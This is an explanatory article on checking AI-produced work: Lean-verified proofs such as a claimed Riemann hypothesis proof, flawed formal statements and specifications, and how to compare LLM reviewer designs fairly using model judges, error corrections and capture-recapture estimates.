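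There seems to be no published test of assigning different perspectives to reviewers of proofs. The closest is probably Ospanov and colleagues' grading method, in which a model argues for each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then judges the arguments over 16 rounds. Compared with the best majority vote of 16 ordinary grades, agreement with experts rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for a Qwen model, but stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Arguing for each grade forces the model to look for evidence it might otherwise ignore, but the method takes extra calls and all the arguments use the same marking scheme. A direct test would have one reviewer look for counterexamples, another fill in every omitted step, and a third use the theorem, then compare their reviews with three open-ended ones.

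### When a computer checks every step

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check in full. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean would accept the first four steps of the divisibility proof once someone supplied the missing reasons. It would reject step 5, because divisibility by 4 and by 6 does not imply divisibility by 24.

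Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work in other proof software. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that AI had produced in 11 days. Nobody can read that much code, but a reviewer who trusts the checking only needs to know exactly which theorem the code proves.

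The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best example. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, and it places all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with Claude. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recounts, it came with a four-page note and no paper, only code. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the 17 million lines as correct, on four grounds:

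1. **The statement is right.** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several independent checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one, provided that set theory is sound.

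The last check resembles a pool of varied reviewers, because a bug in one checker will hopefully not occur in another (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). This variety became more important in 2026, when AI models got good at finding such bugs. The first check matters just as much, and here the reviewers had an advantage they often lack. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof existed, so the statement wasn't written to suit the proof.

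### Does the formal statement say what it should?

A formal statement can go wrong in two ways, one of which is being false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would be found quickly, since a sound checker won't accept a proof of a false statement.

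A statement that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strong. If someone formalizing the divisibility theorem accidentally adds the assumption that p is even, the statement applies to nothing, because no prime greater than 3 is even, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it. Similarly, a version of the Riemann hypothesis that excludes too many zeros might be easy to prove, whereas one that does not exclude the trivial zeros would be false.

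Even a good statement may not be the one in the paper. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena found around 38 whose code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that the code did. One of these papers claims to prove an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

Some statements are also very long once their definitions are included. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions that AI wrote. Xena knows of nobody who has carefully checked them all, and considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that they are right. The proof is good evidence against definitions that make the theorem false, but weaker evidence against definitions that make it too easy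 to prove.

Experiments on programs suggest how common such faults are. In the language Dafny, programmers can write a formal specification of what a program should do, and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets it. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found 10% of the expert-written specifications in one benchmark to be wrong. Zeng and colleagues' own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

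One of their examples is a program that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b. Its specification requires only that the result be at least a. The program is correct and passes the verifier, but a program that always returned a would pass too. A tester who tried a = 1 and b = 2 would notice that the specification allows the wrong answer of 1.

Zeng and colleagues automate this kind of check. They use the verifier to try to prove that any result the specification allows is the one the program gives. If the verifier proves this, and also proves that the program's result meets the specification, the two match exactly. Failure is less informative, because the verifier may be unable to find a proof even when they do match. Only about 7% of the detailed specifications that models wrote for a set of programming exercises passed.

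A program and its specification can reflect the same misunderstanding, so Zeng and colleagues add a second check. A model translates the specification back into ordinary language, and the translation is compared with the original request. This works for theorems too, but the translation has to include the assumptions and definitions, because a model that recognises a famous theorem may describe the theorem as it is usually stated rather than the statement it was given.

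A reviewer can try to use a theorem, even though there is no program to compare it with. Applying the formal divisibility theorem to p = 5 should show that 24 is divisible by 24. With the accidental assumption in place, the reviewer would first have to prove in Lean that 5 is even. This resembles what the tester or user does in perspective-based reading, but nobody seems to have compared it with a checklist or an open-ended reading of the same statements.

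## How can reviewer designs be compared fairly?

No published experiment seems to have compared the main ways of instructing a model reviewer on the same work at the same cost. A team that reviews a lot of AI output can run this comparison itself, and will probably learn more from the result than from an average based on somebody else's code.

### Four designs and one budget

Suppose a team has $6 to spend on reviewing each design document. In its experiment, the team reviews every document under each of four conditions.

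| Arm | Reviews | Budget for each | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 1 | $6 | Find the defects. |
| Checklist | 1 | $6 | Answer every question on the team's list. |
| Pooled open-ended | 3 | $2 | Find the defects. |
| Perspectives | 3 | $2 | The tester writes tests, the designer drafts a more detailed design, and the user writes a manual. Each reports the defects that the work exposes. |

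The most useful comparison is between the last two arms, which have the same number of reviews and the same budget. Comparing the two open-ended arms shows whether one long review is better than three short ones. A single reviewer may stop before spending $6, so the team should report each arm's actual cost as well as the limit.

All four arms need the same model, background material, tools and filter for false reports. The budget should cover merging the reports, but the time people spend checking them is worth reporting separately. The team should write the checklist and the procedures from older documents, not the ones in the test. It would also help to have someone who believes in checklists write the checklist, since researchers' allegiance to particular methods may have affected the inspection experiments.

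If the perspective-based reviewers perform best, a fifth arm with three reviewers who all follow the tester's procedure would help show whether the variety of viewpoints mattered.

### Seeded and natural defects

Seeded defects give the team a known total, but they may be easier to find than natural ones. Mills proposed in 1972 that programmers use seeding to estimate how many real defects a program has. If testers find half of the seeded defects and 15 real ones, the estimate is 30 real defects in all. But if real defects are harder to find and the testers found only a quarter of them, there are actually 60. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) cites an objection by Musa and colleagues that seeded defects are much easier to find.

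A good compromise is to put back defects that people really made. The NASA experiment did this, according to Briand and colleagues. The defects in the bank teller and parking garage documents were made while those documents were being written, and those in the two NASA specifications were found later in development. This makes the defects realistic, but it leaves out any that nobody ever found.

Putting many defects in one file creates another bias. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the vulnerabilities in C files that contained one each, 62% when there were three, and 46% when there were nine. *MultiVulnBench* (Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues) reports a similar drop across 20,000 files. Models seem to stop after finding a few. This could change the ranking of the designs as well as their scores, because three reviewers that each stop early can find different defects.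 Files with many defects may therefore exaggerate the benefit of pooling reviewers' findings.

Natural defects avoid both problems, but the list of them is never complete and favours whoever compiled it. The security company Snyk tested Claude against a list of findings from its own scanner, and *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) notes that the scanner scores 100% because it defines the list. A team can reduce this bias by having people check the unmatched reports from every arm without knowing which arm produced them, adding the real defects to the list, and rescoring every arm.

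### Real changes over several rounds

*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MCR-Bench, the largest recent test on natural defects, built from 2,269 reviews of code changes on GitHub. Each change went through at least two rounds of comments and revisions. A model listed the defects the human reviewers raised and tracked whether each was new, still open, resolved or back again. The researchers ran this labelling three times, kept only the changes on which all three runs agreed, and had at least two developers check each one.

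The models being tested saw the current code and the earlier discussion. The table shows four of the seven. (F1 is an average over tasks, so it doesn't follow exactly from the overall precision and recall.)

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, round 2 | F1, round 6 | F1, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 63% | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62% | 56% | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
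| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 54% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60% | 44% | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

Most models' scores declined in later rounds, but the decline is hard to interpret. About 85% of the changes had three to five rounds, so the scores for round 10 are based on very few changes, and a change that needs ten rounds is probably harder than one that needs two. GPT-5.2 also scored higher in round 7 (0.62) than in round 2. Still, the errors suggest that models lose track of which defects have been fixed. About a third of the false reports were wrong about the state of a defect, typically one that developers had already fixed, and in a quarter of the misses the model had stopped mentioning a defect that was still open.

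These scores mostly measure agreement with human reviewers. About 65% of the listed defects concern things like naming, layout and missing tests, not what the program does. If a model finds a bug the reviewers missed, the scoring counts it as a false report. Zheng and colleagues removed changes that later turned out to have introduced bugs. This makes the list of defects more complete, but it also removes the cases where human review failed, which are where a model reviewer would be most valuable.

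MCR-Bench can also be used to compare designs. GPT-5.2 scored 0.54 with a direct prompt but only 0.31 inside PR-Agent, a ready-made review system. However, PR-Agent's designers built it for a single round of review, and the researchers had to adapt it.

In *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 papers published between 2015 and 2025. They found few tests of whether a reviewer can work out how a change affects the rest of a program or tell when a change should be split up. Few benchmarks run code, and many rely on uncalibrated scores. A team running its own comparison can record whether a developer acted on each report and whether the resulting fix passed the tests, two measures that these benchmarks mostly leave out.

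### Scoring the reports with a model judge

Comparing reviewer designs requires deciding whether each report describes a defect on the list, and counting shared words is a poor way to decide. Zheng and colleagues measured how well several methods agreed with developers' judgements, using a weighted kappa on which 1 is perfect agreement. Two common measures of word overlap scored 0.21 and 0.27, while GPT-5.2 Pro as a judge scored 0.73. The judge still makes mistakes, and it may make more of them for one reviewer design than for another.

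The team can measure these mistakes with two kinds of control:

- **Planted findings** are descriptions of known defects that the team adds to the reports. The share that the judge credits is its sensitivity, s.
- **Sham defects** are plausible defects that the document doesn't contain. The team mixes them into the list that the judge compares with each report. The share that the judge credits is f.

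If the true recall is r, the judge credits a share s of the defects that the reviewer found and a share f of those it missed. The observed recall is therefore

p = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Solving for r gives

r = (p − f) / (s − f)

With p = 0.50, s = 0.98 and f = 0.03, the true recall is 0.47 / 0.95, or 49.5%. The correction hardly matters here because the judge is good. But if another arm has the same observed recall and its reports are so long that the judge credits 10% of the shams, its true recall is 0.40 / 0.88, or 45.5%, which is four points lower than the first arm's.

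Farrag used this correction in the study of design reviewers. Three models from different families judged the reports without knowing which reviewer had written them. They credited 3,362 of 3,384 planted findings (99.3%) and 26 of 2,256 shams (1.2%). Of those 26 shams, 11 were in the Opus personas' reports, which made up only an eighth of the total. Correcting each arm separately therefore widened the personas' deficit from 5.4 points to 7.8.

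Longer reports made the problem worse. When Farrag added the personas' separate stage reports to their final report, the number of credited shams rose from 11 to 24 out of 282. Observed recall rose by 7.1 points, but a rough correction, assuming the same sensitivity for both, leaves a gain of about 5. (Some credited shams may be the reviewer's fault, because a reviewer can make a false report that happens to match a sham.)

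The correction assumes that the judge assesses reviewers' own findings as accurately as it assesses the controls. Planted findings are probably clearer than real ones, so people should also check a sample of the judge's decisions on real reports. The judge's error rates may differ between arms, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends sharing error rates across arms only with a justification.

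A precise corrected result also requires enough controls. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), 48 calibration items per arm were too few. A weak judge needs more, because dividing by a small s − f magnifies every error. Correction cannot work at all when the judge credits nothing, as in a batch described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where the judge reported no defects and people confirmed 23.

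### Estimating what every reviewer missed

A team can use capture-recapture to estimate how many natural defects remain after all the reviews. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of animals in an area. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. For defects, two reviews replace the two catches.

Suppose one review finds 20 defects, another finds 15, and 10 of them are the same. The second review found half of what the first one found, so it probably found about half of everything. The estimated total is

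20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two reviews found 25 different defects, which leaves about five.

False reports must be removed before calculating the estimate. If each review also contains five false reports that the other lacks, the estimate rises from 30 to 25 × 20 / 10, or 50. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that ecologists have the same problem when a genotyping error creates a "ghost" animal that nobody can recapture.

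The estimate also assumes that a defect found in one review is no more likely than any other to be found in the second. The table shows what three of the reviewer pairs from the earlier discussion of pooling would each find, on average, in a document with 40 defects, 20 in each half.

| Pair of reviewers | Each finds | Both find | Pair finds in all | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, catching 90% of one half and 30% of the other | 24 | 18 | 30 | 32 |
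| Generalists, catching 60% of both | 24 | 14.4 | 33.6 | 40 |
| Opposite strengths | 24 | 10.8 | 37.2 | 53 |

The identical pair found 75% of the defects, but capture-recapture puts the figure at 94% (30 of an estimated 32). The pair with opposite strengths found 93%, but the estimate is 70%. A team that used capture-recapture to compare copies of one reviewer with specialists could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

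Farrag's seeded documents show how large the error can be when the reviewer is a model. An average run of the single reviewer found 88 of the 141 omitted decisions, and two runs had about 82 in common. From these numbers, the formula estimates a total of about 95 omitted decisions, which is a third too low, because the reviewer missed 43 of them in every run.

Small teams of people also produce estimates that are too low. Briand and colleagues tested six versions of the method on eight sets of NASA reviews with a known number of defects. They combined the readers into every possible team of a given size. With fewer than four readers, no version was accurate enough to use. The version they recommend, the jackknife estimator, accounts for some defects being harder to find than others. Its estimates were typically 27% too low with three readers and reasonably accurate with four or more, though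 individual estimates still varied a lot.

Other inspection studies mostly agree. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* also found underestimates, and reduced them by grouping defects according to how many readers had found each one. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations recommend the jackknife but that few people have applied the method in practice. But *Evaluation of capture recapture models*, which used natural defects in student requirements documents, found that estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

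Adding copies of one model should improve the estimate less than adding people does, and reviews by different models may also be too similar. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of AI reviewers of scientific papers raised similar points about 20% of the time, compared with 5 to 8% for pairs that included a person.

When a capture-recapture estimate fails, nothing in the result shows it. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applied the method to the logs of AI agents, treating each log as a reviewer. When the logs became a fifth more likely to lose the actions that one of them could never record, the 95% interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. If the reviewers are copies of one model, a low estimate of the remaining defects is a poor reason to stop reviewing, though a high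 one is a good reason to review again once the false reports have been removed.

### How many documents, and how many runs?

Documents differ a lot in difficulty, so the analysis should be paired. For each document, the team subtracts one arm's recall from the other's, and it then averages the differences. To get an interval for that average, it can draw a random sample of the same size as its document set, allowing repeats, recalculate the average, and repeat both steps a few thousand times. Farrag did this 2,000 times and recalculated the judge's error rates each time, so the interval includes the uncertainty about those rates.

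The number of documents needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap is roughly

8 × (standard deviation of the differences / gap)²

Farrag's interval for the personas implies a standard deviation of about 16 points. A team with similar documents would need about 20 of them to detect a gap of 10 points and about 80 to detect a gap of 5. Farrag's documents had nine seeded defects each. Each change in MCR-Bench has about two, so scores vary more and a team would need more changes than documents.

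Reviewing the same documents repeatedly is no substitute for reviewing more documents. Three reviews of 47 documents with nine defects each give 1,269 chances to find a defect, but the sample is still 47 documents. Some repetition is necessary, however, because a single run can do well by chance. Snyk (2026) ran identical security reviews five times each. Of the 161 distinct findings that weren't on its reference list, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs and 22 appeared in all five. Two or three runs per document would show how much each arm varies, and any remaining money is better spent on more documents.

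The team should write down its analysis before the first run, including:

1. **The main comparison.** Four arms allow six comparisons, and testing all of them at the usual 5% level gives up to about a one in four chance of at least one false alarm.
2. **The smallest gap that matters.** If the whole interval lies within that margin, the team can call two arms equivalent. Farrag chose 15 points, which seems too generous, since perspectives gained only about 12 points in the Bosch experiment.
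3. **The treatment of failed runs.** Theodoro set aside 23 of 300 planned runs because of technical faults. The method met its target on the remaining 277, but not clearly if the missing runs count as failures.
4. **The random choices.** In another of Theodoro's tests, the interval had to contain the true number at least 90% of the time. It did so 94% of the time with the random seed chosen in advance and 89% of the time across 30 new ones.

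A pilot on a few documents will expose problems with the prompts and the judge. On Farrag's first 12 documents, the judges credited more than 5% of the shams in the personas' reports, over the limit set in advance. Farrag rewrote the judging instructions, then kept them unchanged while scoring the other 35 documents. A team that revises its instructions after a pilot should leave the pilot documents out of its main result.
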